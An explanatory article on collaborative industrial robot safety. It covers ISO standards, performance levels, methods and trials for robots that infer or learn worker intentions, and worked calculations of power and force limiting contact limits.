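# Industrial cobot safety and robots that infer and adapt to worker intentions

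## What a cobot is, and what reading a worker's intention adds

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a powered industrial robot arm designed to share a space with people or touch them, with no fence between them. Typical jobs are handing over parts, loading machines and stacking boxes. The word dates from 1996, and *A comprehensive review and bibliometric analysis on collaborative robotics for industry* (Haghighi, Cheraghi and colleagues, 2025) traces it to passive manipulators, which, unlike today's cobots, did not move under their own power.

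A conventional industrial robot stands in a fenced cell that protects people by keeping them out while it moves. The arm can therefore be heavy and fast, but Singh (2026) points out in *Cobots vs Industrial Robots* that the fence takes up floor space and makes a production line hard to rearrange. Cobots are built with less load capacity, reach and speed, because a lighter and slower arm transfers less energy in a collision. Singh counts about 66,000 cobots among the 603,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2025, or 11%. Manufacturing Dive, citing the market research firm Omdia, reports that nearly 150,000 cobots were shipped that year. Shipments and installations differ, but a gap that wide probably also reflects disagreement about which machines count as cobots.

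The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes the main safety standard for industrial robots, dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 because, in its view, only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative (ISO, 2025). An application means the robot together with its tool, workpieces, task program and surrounding machinery. People may be able to work next to an arm that holds a padded gripper but not next to the same arm holding a blade. ISO's own example is the load, since a small hot metal bolt can do harm where a large box of paper tissues cannot. "Cobot" is still the everyday word for an industrial robot in a collaborative application.

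ISO 10218-2 has requirements for three ways of protecting people in such an application:

- Power and force limiting (PFL) allows the arm to touch the worker but keeps the force and pressure of the contact within set limits. These biomechanical limits differ from one region of the body to another.
- Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) tracks the gap between worker and robot, and slows or stops the robot so that it is at rest before the worker can reach it. The smallest gap that SSM allows at a given moment is the protective separation distance.
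- Hand-guided control lets the worker move the arm by hand, for instance to teach it a task. The worker leads the motion, so the robot has no need to work out where the worker is going.

None of these methods depends on what the worker means to do. SSM slows the arm as much for a hand reaching for a screwdriver as for one reaching into the robot's path, if both are equally close and equally fast, and this slows production. Fraunhofer IPA's *Safety Study AI Innovation Center* (2025) reports a survey in which 53% of participants found current safety technology inadequate for robots without fences. Their reasons included poor economics and limited situational awareness.

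The proposed remedy is intention inference, which means estimating from a worker's movements or actions what the worker is about to do or wants done. A robot with a good estimate could fetch the next part before anyone asked for it and keep moving when the worker was about to turn away. Another approach, which doesn't need this estimate, is to tell the worker what the robot will do. Fraunhofer's *Cognitive robotics and new safety technologies for human robot collaboration* describes a system that projects the robot's next move into the workspace and switches off entirely if its cameras or projectors stop working.

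### Fixed programs, frozen models and online learning

A robot might hand parts to a worker who assembles gearboxes at a bench. With a fixed program, it delivers the housing, bearing, shaft and cover in that order, each to the same spot, whoever is working there. A draft vocabulary from ISO (2025) separates two layers of this software. The task program, written by a task programmer, holds the instructions for the particular job. The control program underneath defines the robot's capabilities and responses, and only the manufacturer can modify it after installation.

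A fixed program can still respond to people. The SR-1 system that Sensory Robotics (2026) announced in June uses 3D sensors to create a live safety zone around a robot. Under a fixed rule based on distance, the robot runs at full speed when the area is clear, slows as a person approaches and stops when the person gets too close.

Developers train a frozen model on examples of people working, and its parameters stay fixed once the robot is in use. At the gearbox bench, the model might estimate from camera images of the worker's hands that there is a 90% chance the worker will need the bearing next, and the robot would start to fetch it. The robot's behaviour varies with what the camera picks up, but a tester who replays last month's recordings can expect the same outputs as last month, at least until the supplier installs an update.

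Online learning removes that assurance because the model's parameters change during use, in response to the worker's behaviour or corrections. The model running on Friday is no longer the one that was tested on Monday. After a week with someone who likes to seat both bearings before touching the shaft, the robot brings both bearings first, but it may also have changed how early it starts moving and how close it comes.

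"Adaptation" is an ambiguous word in this literature. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) is about a robot adjusting to intentions that change during the work. A tracker can revise its estimate of the worker's goal many times a second without changing any of its model's parameters, so a robot can look responsive even when its model isn't learning.

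The great majority of cobots that factories can buy today run a fixed program and protect workers by limiting contact force or maintaining distance. A recent example is the SR-1, which is certified by the testing company UL.

Frozen models that predict what workers will do are mostly still in laboratories. In September 2026, *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* reported 91.86% accuracy in recognising intentions on an experimental platform built around a UR3, a small commercial robot arm. According to its note to practitioners, changing light, blocked views and sensor noise weaken systems that rely on a single kind of sensor.

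Vendors have nonetheless begun to market the idea. In January 2026, the sensing company Algorized (2026) and the robot maker KUKA presented a "Predictive Safety Engine" at the CES trade fair in Las Vegas, claiming that it lets a robot arm "understand intent, anticipate movement, and adapt". According to a later announcement, MassRobotics' *Algorized and Asahi Kasei Microdevices Redefine People Sensing*, the model uses radar, detects breathing from tiny chest movements, and distinguishes a person approaching a robot from one walking past. That last ability is a modest form of intention inference, and the claim is plausible. Both announcements are marketing for demonstrations, which is much weaker evidence than a certificate or a year of use on a production line.

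As of late 2026, online learning, in which a robot keeps learning from the worker beside it, appears to exist mainly in laboratories. Freddy Kuo, an executive who helps develop AI models for robots, spoke of it in the future tense when he told Manufacturing Dive that cobots "will be able to learn and adjust to virtually any environment or task".

### Safety functions and performance levels

Engineers require a robot's safety functions to be more reliable than the rest of its software. A safety function is a control function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when someone steps through a light curtain. Choosing which bearing to pick up is normally not a safety function.

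Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, divide a safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction. A light curtain or an emergency-stop button handles detection, a safety controller evaluates the signal, and a pair of switches often stops the machine by cutting the power. The function's reliability depends on all three parts, so engineers estimate how often each will fail in a way that leaves people unprotected. The estimate depends on the circuit's redundancy, how long its channels run on average before a dangerous fault, what share of such faults the self-checks catch, and how well the redundant parts resist failing together from a single cause.

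The result is a rate of dangerous failures per hour, which ISO 13849-1 converts into a performance level (PL) from a, the lowest, to e, the highest. PL d means a rate of at least 1 in 10 million and below 1 in a million per hour. For a machine that runs one shift, or about 2,000 hours a year, the chance of a dangerous failure each year is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500. PL e requires a rate ten times lower. In a Siemens emergency-stop design that Ding and colleagues use as a reference, the detection link has about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours and the evaluation link has 5, and both reach PL e.

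If the intention model's 91.86% accuracy carried over to the gearbox bench and the model made one prediction a minute, it would be wrong about five times an hour. That rate isn't directly comparable with the figures above, because most wrong predictions would hurt nobody, whereas the hourly rate in ISO 13849-1 covers dangerous hardware faults. A model can also mispredict a worker's intention while all the hardware works correctly, so a low failure rate for the computer that runs the model is no evidence that the model's predictions are accurate.

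A component whose reliability is unproven can still be used if the safety function doesn't depend on it. Ding and colleagues used a robot with a laser sensor that stops it in front of obstacles. The sensor probably makes the cell safer, but they had not established its reliability, so they left it out of the safety argument and relied on the light curtain. An intention model could likewise serve as a planner whose commands a separate, verified safety layer can override.

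An arm bolted to a bench makes this easier because stopping is normally a safe response to uncertainty. Ding and colleagues call such machines fail-passive. Cutting the power makes them coast or brake to a harmless standstill, whereas a walking humanoid would fall over.

### Three standards and three roles

The relevant safety standards form a hierarchy. ISO 12100 is a general (type-A) standard that sets out how to assess and reduce the risks of any machine. Type-B standards cover one aspect of safety across many machines, and ISO 13849-1 is the one for the reliability of control systems. ISO 10218 is a type-C standard, specific to industrial robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the type-C standard takes precedence where it conflicts with the others. In practice, a firm uses ISO 12100 to find the hazards,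 ISO 10218 to look up what a robot application needs, and ISO 13849-1 to show that the safety functions are reliable enough.

ISO 10218 has two parts because two firms usually share the work. Part 1 is for the robot maker, who sells an arm and a controller that have not yet been set up for a specific task, which the law calls partly completed machinery. Part 2 is for the integrator, who adds the gripper, the program and the safeguards, assesses the risks of the finished application and checks that the protection works. In the introduction to Part 1, ISO (2025) allows the safety functions for a collaborative task to be provided by the robot, a separate protective device, or both, so the maker and integrator each need to know which functions the other has provided.

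The user is whoever is responsible for using the application, usually the employer. A factory that builds its own cell is both integrator and user. When the two are separate, the standard recommends that they work closely together on the risk assessment from early on, according to *More safety for humans and machines*, a guide from the safety sensor manufacturer SICK. The user knows things the integrator may not, for example that the night shift puts the parts tray on the wrong side.

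A robot that infers intentions complicates this division of labour. The model that does the inferring may come from a fourth firm, as when Algorized supplies one for a KUKA arm. And if the model keeps learning during use, the robot's behaviour will keep changing after the integrator has signed the papers and left only the user on site.

### The example cell

The numbers for the gearbox bench example are illustrative. They don't describe any particular product, and they are round so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

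| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Mass of the robot's moving parts | 20 kg |
| Payload (gripper and gearbox part together) | 2 kg |
| Speed of the arm during a handover | 1.0 m/s |
| Reaction time, from detecting a person to the start of braking | 0.1 s |
| Stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill | 0.3 s |
| Stopping distance, over the same interval | 0.15 m |

At 1.0 m/s, the arm travels 0.10 m during the reaction time, before the brakes act, and another 0.15 m while braking. After the sensors detect a hand, the arm therefore travels a total of 0.25 m over 0.4 s before it stops.

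Suppose the worker, after seating a bearing, nearly always turns left to pick up a torque wrench. A model trained on that habit predicts the turn, and the robot swings in from the right with the shaft. This time the worker has dropped a retaining ring and reaches right to catch it. If the robot uses the prediction only to choose which part to fetch, the mistake does little harm, because the safety layer still measures the real distance and stops the arm. If the prediction also determines how fast the arm may move near the worker, or how small the gap may become, the arm is moving at full speed towards a hand that the model predicted would be somewhere else.

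In a June 2026 interview quoted in Manufacturing Digital's *NVIDIA & Agility*, Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, said there is always a chance that the AI models controlling robots will make a mistake, and someone has to know how the robot will respond when they do. For a cobot that reads intentions, a narrower question that is easier to test is whether the worker is still protected if the robot misreads the worker's intention.

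## Robots that predict a worker's next move: methods and trial results

Every method of predicting a worker's next move is sometimes wrong. The methods differ in the mistakes they make and in whether the robot can detect a mistake before it matters. Bayesian goal inference is the simplest to work through by hand. It estimates which of several known places a worker's hand is heading for.

### Bayesian goal inference

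The engineer first lists the possible goals. At the gearbox bench, these might be only bin A, which holds bearings, and bin B, which holds shafts. Before the hand moves, each goal has a prior, which is the probability that the worker wants it. Cameras then track the hand, and the robot computes a likelihood for each goal, which is how probable the observed movement would be if the worker were reaching for it. People usually reach fairly directly, so the likelihood falls as the detour grows, meaning the extra distance the observed movement adds compared with a straight line to the bin. The robot multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the updated probability of each goal.

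A convenient formula for the likelihood is exp(−β × detour), where β sets how strongly the robot expects people to take the direct route. Suppose β is 10 per metre, both bins have the same prior, and the hand has so far made a detour of 0.02 m if the worker is reaching for bin A, or 0.15 m if the worker is reaching for bin B.

| | Bin A | Bin B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Detour | 0.02 m | 0.15 m |
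| Likelihood, exp(−10 × detour) | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Posterior | 0.79 | 0.21 |

(The table leaves out a scaling constant, on the assumption that it is the same for both bins.)

The posterior becomes the prior for the next movement, so evidence builds up quickly. A second movement with the same two detours would raise the probability of bin A from 0.79 to 0.93. The probabilities also depend on numbers the engineer chose. With β at 1 per metre, the first movement would have given bin A only 0.53. If the worker had just taken a bearing, so that bin A started with a prior of 0.2, the same movement would have raised it to 0.48, and bin B would still have been slightly more likely.

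*Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) suggests three sources of sensible priors: people tend to reach for things close to them, they usually look at what they are about to grasp, and in a grasping task they are more likely to reach for an object than for empty space.

Workers also change their minds. The tracker in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* accounts for this by including a 1% chance, at each of 30 updates a second, that the worker has switched goals, or roughly a one in four chance every second. This keeps old evidence from fixing the estimate on an earlier goal. The robot acts only after one goal's probability has stayed above 0.8 for two seconds. The wait keeps it from responding to hands that are only passing by, but also uses up much of the time that prediction was supposed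 to save.

Predicting a movement earlier gives the robot more time to react but makes errors more likely. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) tested a Bayesian model of this kind on 194 movements of a computer cursor. The model picked the right target 74.6% of the time a quarter of the way along the cursor's path, 91.2% at the halfway point and 98.7% at three quarters. The arm in the example cell needs 0.4 s to react and stop. If a worker's reach takes 0.8 s at a steady speed, the arm must start reacting by the halfway point to stop before the hand arrives. At cursor accuracy, about one prediction in eleven would be wrong at that point, and a hand moving in three dimensions among parts and tools may well be harder to predict than a cursor.

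A robot can also act to get better evidence of a person's goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot plans several turns ahead in a shared cooking task and favours actions that will lead the person to choose a next ingredient that distinguishes between the recipes they are most likely making.

### Goals that are not on the list

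Suppose the worker drops a screw that lands close to the line between the hand and bin A, then reaches for it with the same movement as before. The detours are the same, so the robot still gives bin A a probability of 79%. It can't give the screw any probability, because the screw is not on the list and the probabilities on the list must add up to 1.

The posterior depends only on the difference between the two detours, which is 0.13 m here, so a stranger movement would not make the robot less certain. If the hand went in quite another direction, with detours of 0.52 m and 0.65 m, the posterior would still be 0.79. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) identify the same flaw in robots that learn people's objectives, whose methods estimate which hypothesis is correct but not whether any of them is.

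One response is confidence-aware prediction. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot estimate β as it worked instead of fixing it in advance. They treat β as a measure of how well the model currently explains what the person is doing, whereas other researchers had usually interpreted it as a measure of how rational the person is.

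The robot estimates β from how directly the person moves. A high β gives nearly all the probability to direct movements, while a low β makes all movements about equally likely, so an indirect movement is evidence for a low β. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every observation. After a few indirect movements, the low values become more probable, the predicted positions of the person spread out, and the planner leaves more room. In the bench example, a drop in β from 10 to 1 per metre would cut the predicted probability of bin A from 79% to 53%.

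Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. In one set of walks, people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone's model did not include. The drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than drones with a fixed high or low β. In another set, the case most like the dropped screw, people walked to a goal that was missing from the list. The drone that estimated β was several seconds faster than the others but came about as close to the person as they did.

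The method also assumes that the person does not react to the robot, which is reasonable for a small drone but a poor assumption for a worker and a robot arm sharing a bench. Its confidence estimate drops only after the person has behaved unexpectedly. If that takes three frames from a camera running at 30 frames a second, the arm in the example cell travels another 0.10 m before the estimate drops.

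The screw in the example might not lower the robot's confidence. A detour of 0.02 m looks like a nearly perfect reach for bin A, so β would stay high until the hand stopped short of the bin. Confidence-aware prediction only detects movements that fit the model badly, so it misses a wrong goal that happens to fit well.

### Learned motion prediction

Another approach predicts the worker's movement directly, without a list of goals. A neural network uses the recent positions of the worker's joints to predict their positions over the next second or so. Developers train the network on recordings of people moving and can then run it with its weights fixed.

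The Robot Report describes a method from Przemyslaw Lasota and colleagues that uses timing to tell apart two movements through the same point. Older techniques matched the hand to the nearest point on a typical path, so they could mistake a hand on its way out for one on its way back. If the movement began only a moment ago, the hand is probably still on its way out. The team tested the method on recordings from a factory experiment with the carmaker BMW, and on hand movements of people reaching across a table to place a bolt that a robot would then seal. On both, it estimated people's progress along a path better than the techniques the team compared it with.

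A learned predictor doesn't rely on a fixed list of possibilities, but its training data may still lack examples of a worker dropping a screw. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) attach statistical bounds to such predictions and warn that learned models can fail catastrophically on inputs unlike their training data. A network that has seen thousands of people reach for bins and none crouch under a bench will still output a smooth path for a crouching worker.

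### Trials of predictive robots

*Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) describes an early experiment on whether these methods help people at work. Participants shared a task with a robot that adapted its movements to them and with one that always took the shortest path. They finished 5.57% faster with the adaptive robot, which would save about half a minute on a ten-minute job. The robot was idle 17.3% less, the people were idle 2.96% less, and the average distance between them was 15.1% greater. Participants also reported feeling safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot.

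Improving both speed and distance is a good result, since a robot can usually gain one by giving up some of the other. But the comparison was with a robot that takes the shortest path regardless of the person, which is a weak baseline. The experiment supports planning around people, but is weaker evidence that the planner needs to predict them. In this line of work, protection also came from a separate safety system, not the adaptive planner. *Developing safe and efficient robotic assistants for close-proximity human-robot collaboration* (Lasota, 2014) describes this system, which continuously computes the distance between person and robot from a virtual model of the workspace.

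A trial from September 2026 used a better baseline, a reactive planner that considers only where the person is now. *Proactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Cooperation* (Basei, Lamon and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a planner that uses a learned predictor. Ten people assembled blocks in five-minute sessions while a UR5e, a small commercial arm, moved parts in the same area. A network that had not been retrained for the task predicted each person's movements over the next second. The predictive planner then searched for a path that would avoid the person's predicted position at the moment the arm got there.

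With prediction, the robot completed an average of 15.5 tasks per session instead of 12.7, a gain of 22%. It stopped to replan 0.20 times per task instead of 0.41, or about three times per session instead of five. It also more often changed its path while moving, 2.66 times per task instead of 0.49, because it kept preparing new plans in the background.

The arm still followed the distance rules alongside the prediction, adjusting its speed to the measured distance. If the planner predicted a collision before a new plan could be ready, the arm stopped at once and switched to an emergency plan. This plan took at most 0.01 s to compute and assumed that the person would stay still.

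Basei and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. They had advised participants to move as little as possible in front of the robot, so the trial provides little evidence about sudden movements, such as lunging across the bench for a retaining ring. They measured tasks, planning time and replanning, but did not report how close the arm came to anyone.

Robots may also gain efficiency without predicting the worker's next move. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) reports efficiency gains of up to 60% over standard approaches from a robot that reacts quickly to the person's current state and accounts for how much the safety rules would slow it on each path. That figure is a maximum, so it isn't comparable with the average gain of 22%. Still, faster replanning may provide some of the apparent benefit of reading intentions. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware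 Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) also avoids modelling the worker's goals. Its robot learns in which situations the safety function tends to slow it down, whatever that function is, and picks its next task accordingly. At the gearbox bench, such a robot might learn to fetch covers from the far shelf while the worker leans over the housing.

Wrong predictions did little harm in one online game. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) had 196 people share on-screen tasks with virtual robots. One robot used Bayesian inference to guess the person's next task and replanned its own work to fit. Its leading guess was wrong about 27% of the time, but teams with this robot still finished each layout of tasks 0.47 s sooner than teams with a robot that replanned only once the person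 had arrived at a task. Participants also rated the predicting robot 0.91 points higher on a seven-point scale. Teams whose robot had perfect knowledge of the person's choice were only another 0.34 s faster.

That tolerance of error doesn't apply to a real robot arm. A wrong guess in the game sent an avatar to the wrong circle and could not hurt anyone. The software also moved the human avatar along a preset curve, so participants could not hesitate or reach back. Liu and colleagues point out that prediction may add nothing where a factory schedules the work in advance. Assembling a gearbox in one fixed order is close to that case. They also cite research in which people preferred the robot to take the lead.

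Misreadings are more awkward with a physical robot. In the study of hierarchical intention tracking, people lined up parts in four places and a UR5e robot arm pushed them together. The arm normally steered away from the person's hand. When the hand approached the gripper, the system treated this as a request for help and moved the arm towards the hand so that the person could guide it. A hand that was only passing the gripper could trigger the same response. One version of the system corrected this error by returning the arm to its task if the hand appeared to be heading for another area for more than a second.

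Ten people worked with the self-correcting version and three alternatives, six times each.

| Mode | Completion time | Average force the person applied | Perceived safety (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person guides the arm throughout | 64 s | 9.4 N | 4.3 |
| Robot tracks task goals only, no help with failures | 103 s | none | 4.1 |
| Robot also infers requests for help | 171 s | 1.3 N | 3.4 |
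| The same, with self-correction | 167 s | 1.0 N | 3.7 |

The robots that inferred the most were the slowest. Some of the extra time went on fixing failed assemblies, while the goals-only robot left an average of 1.84 unfixed per trial. The robots that inferred more reduced people's physical effort, and people trusted the self-correcting robot more than any of the others. Both robots that inferred requests for help received lower ratings for perceived safety, but with ten participants, only the difference between the version without self-correction and hand guiding was statistically significant.

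The self-correcting system misread a hand 0.86 times per trial on average. In trials with at least one misreading, self-correction cut the energy people spent from 20.5 to 9.3 joules, because they no longer had to push away an arm that had moved in to assist. This helps with comfort, but a check that takes more than a second is too slow to protect against a collision. The arm in the example cell would travel over a metre in that time. The researchers ran their own arm at 30% of its maximum speed.

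Some designers would let the robot's inferences about the worker set the safe distance. In *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026) draw three circles around the worker: one for normal work, a wider one for outstretched arms, and the widest for a person falling over. A robot that always stays outside the widest circle has little space to work in, so they propose that it choose a circle according to the situation, using a model that also includes the worker's mood and motivation. They have tested this only in simulation. If the robot misreads the situation and chooses too small a circle, it could seriously injure a worker who falls, and a camera can seldom detect a fall much in advance.

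### Learning from a push

All of these methods can run with a frozen model. When the robot learns online, pushing its arm is one of the most direct ways for a worker to teach it.

The approach goes back to Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*. Conventional controllers treat a push as a disturbance: the arm gives way, then returns to its original path when the person lets go. Bajcsy and colleagues treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. Their robot scores each possible path by a handful of features, such as height above the table or distance from the person, and multiplies each feature by a weight. The weights are what the robot learns. A push bends the planned path into a corrected one, and the robot compares the two:

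new weight = old weight + learning rate × (feature on corrected path − feature on planned path)

The robot then replans with the new weights and continues. It repeats the update at every time step while the push lasts, so its behaviour can change during the current movement.

In the experiment, ten people corrected a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup. The arm started with a wrong objective in each of three tasks: it tilted the cup, lifted it too high, or carried it over a laptop. Participants needed significantly less force and less contact time to correct the learning robot than a conventional controller, and its paths came closer to the desired ones. They rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, and the conventional controller's at 1.7, but did not find the learning robot any easier to predict. One participant said that after a hard push it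 would sometimes "fall into another mode".

Bajcsy and colleagues gave the robot only two features per task, speed and the one that needed correcting, so there was little doubt about what a push meant. They acknowledge that with more features, a push may apply to only some of them, and the robot will have to work out which.

Suppose the robot at the gearbox bench scores its path by average height and average distance from the worker. Height has a weight of 0 and distance a weight of 1.0, so paths farther from the worker score higher. The learning rate is 2. The worker wants the shaft delivered lower and pushes the arm down, but because of where the worker is standing, the push also moves the arm inwards. The corrected path is 0.10 m lower and 0.05 m closer to the worker.

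The weight for height becomes 0 + 2 × (−0.10) = −0.2, so the robot now favors lower paths, as the worker intended. The weight for distance becomes 1.0 + 2 × (−0.05) = 0.9, so the robot also gives slightly less priority to keeping away, which the worker never asked for. Ten such updates would bring the distance weight to zero. The robot updates throughout a push, so that could take fewer than ten pushes.

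Giving the robot more features makes a push more ambiguous, but giving it fewer makes it more likely that none of them captures the worker's goal. If the worker pushes the arm aside because its shadow falls on a gauge, and no feature describes shadows, the robot will still attribute the push to height or distance. Bobu and colleagues studied this problem in robots that learn from pushes. A worker may also push several times to express a single wish, and *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that robots that learn from each push separately miss what the pushes mean together.

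If the robot misinterprets a worker's push, it may stop more often, but a separate safety layer still enforces the same minimum distance between them, as it does when a prediction is wrong.

### Learning from ratings

Workers can also teach a robot by judging its behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate what the robot does or say which of two behaviours they prefer. Developers turn these judgements into a reward and train the robot's control policy to increase it. This is usually slower than learning from pushes. Developers often train the policy in simulation first and adjust it later with human feedback, and they could freeze it before the robot reaches a factory.

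*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, October 2026) screened 199 records and found 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 that tested real people and measured effects on both the person and the robot. Only three concerned industrial work. Ten had fewer than 25 participants, and the larger ones did not recruit the people who would use the robots. Researchers most often asked participants how satisfied they were. One study measured trust and one measured perceived safety, so there is very little evidence on whether robots trained with human feedback are safer to work beside.

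Coroiu and colleagues then ran an experiment on who should decide when the worker gives feedback. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted the contents of crates that a humanoid robot brought and took away. They gave a thumbs up or thumbs down on whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. For 21 people, the question appeared after every third crate, while the other 23 opened it whenever they wanted. The aim was to find out whether the answers would be worth learning from, so the robot did not learn from them during the experiment.

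Prompting produced more answers per person (9.2 against 5.2) with no clear increase in mental effort. But 93% of the prompted answers were positive, compared with 78% of the unprompted ones, so a robot trained on the prompted answers would have had less negative feedback to adapt to. The unprompted answers were a much better match for how safe people said after the session that they had felt. There was weaker evidence that they also tracked how close the robot had come to colliding with the person.

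Workers left to give feedback on their own may give none. Coroiu and colleagues had to exclude four further participants for this reason, and a robot that counted silence as approval would have misread them if they were unhappy. The comparison between the two groups is also imperfect. The prompts appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged a thumbs up. And because the robots always stopped within 1 m of anyone and nobody got hit, some participants may have judged the distance sufficient even when it made them uneasy.

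## Power and force limiting: keeping contact within pain limits

A robot that misreads a worker may touch them. Power and force limiting (PFL) allows this contact but is meant to keep it too weak to injure anyone. The force depends on the arm's speed and mass, which part of the body it hits, and whether that part can move away.

Hartmann and colleagues explain that ISO 10218-2:2025 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part against something solid, such as a hand against the bench, so the part cannot recoil. In transient contact, the robot strikes a part that can recoil. The distinction comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that ISO has largely merged into the 2025 standard.

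Both documents list biomechanical limits for 29 points on the body. The limits cover both force and pressure (force divided by contact area), because a narrow edge can hurt at a force that would not hurt if applied by a broad pad. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ISO carried the values over unchanged into Annex M of the new standard. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance, not requirements. But the binding text refers to it, so Hartmann and colleagues consider it essential for configuring safety functions.

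The limits for transient contact are twice those for quasi-static contact, because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a lasting one. The doubling does not apply to the skull, forehead and face. The 2025 edition also requires a specific assessment of contact with the head and face.

The table uses force limits, stiffnesses and masses from ISO/TS 15066, as listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The last column gives the resulting speed limit for the example cell if the body part is free to recoil.

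| Body region | Force limit, trapped | Force limit, free | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.22 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.72 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s |

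A force of 140 N is about the weight of 14 kg. The effective mass of a body part is the mass that resists the blow. An average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the specification uses 2 kg because the upper arm and shoulder also resist.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

ISO/TS 15066 models a collision between a robot and a body part as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents the soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from this model step by step.

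Suppose a robot of mass m_R moves at speed v towards a body part of mass m_H that is at rest. After contact, the tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which is when the force peaks. Because momentum is conserved, that common speed is m_R × v / (m_R + m_H). The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the contact, and the tissue has stored the difference:

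stored energy = ½μv², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores F²/2k. Setting F to the force limit gives the highest permitted speed:

F²/2k = ½μv², so v = F / √(μk)

For the robot's mass, ISO/TS 15066 uses the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. In the example cell, this is 2 + 20/2 = 12 kg.

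For a free hand, μ is 0.6 × 12 / 12.6 = 0.571 kg, and the speed limit is 280 / √(0.571 × 75,000) = 1.35 m/s. For the chest, μ is 40 × 12 / 52 = 9.23 kg, and the speed limit is 280 / √(9.23 × 25,000) = 0.58 m/s. The chest has a lower speed limit, despite being softer and having the same force limit, because the heavy torso hardly moves out of the way as a light hand would. At the cell's handover speed of 1.0 m/s, the formula predicts 207 N on a free hand, which is within the 280 N force limit, and 480 N on the chest, which exceeds it.

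A trapped hand cannot move away, so Zanella and colleagues treat it as infinitely heavy, which makes μ equal to the robot's full 12 kg. With the quasi-static limit of 140 N, the arm may then move at only 0.15 m/s. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for a trapped hand but uses the same hand mass as for a free one, which would allow 0.68 m/s. Zanella and colleagues warn that this may underestimate the risk.

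Many cobots stop or back away when they detect a collision, but according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), this reaction comes too late to reduce the first peak in force by much. In the spring model, the force peaks about 4 ms after contact with a free hand and 30 ms after contact with the chest. If the example robot takes its usual 100 ms to start braking, both peaks have already passed. Stopping does help a trapped hand, because it limits how hard and how long the robot keeps pressing.

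*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the speed limit severely conservative. One complaint is that the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues reply that the limit does not need this assumption, because the force peaks before any bounce.

The other complaint, that the rule for the robot's mass often overestimates it, is better founded. The mass that a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, calculated 5.5 kg for a small Franka Emika arm with the rule, but 2.9 kg from the arm's dynamics in the position they tested. In some postures, however, Zanella and colleagues note that the effective mass is higher than the rule assumes, and the permitted speed is then too high.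 Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm respond to contact as if it were lighter, which allowed higher speeds within the limits in their simulations. The speed limit would then depend on that controller working correctly.

### Measuring contact on site

Unlike the 2011 edition, the 2025 edition requires integrators to measure forces and pressures instead of relying on the formula alone. Annex N describes how. The integrator has the robot hit or press a measuring device at the points where the worst contacts could occur. The device contains a spring and a layer of damping material that imitate the body region. For the back of the hand, the force may reach 280 N in the first half second and must stay below 140 N after that.

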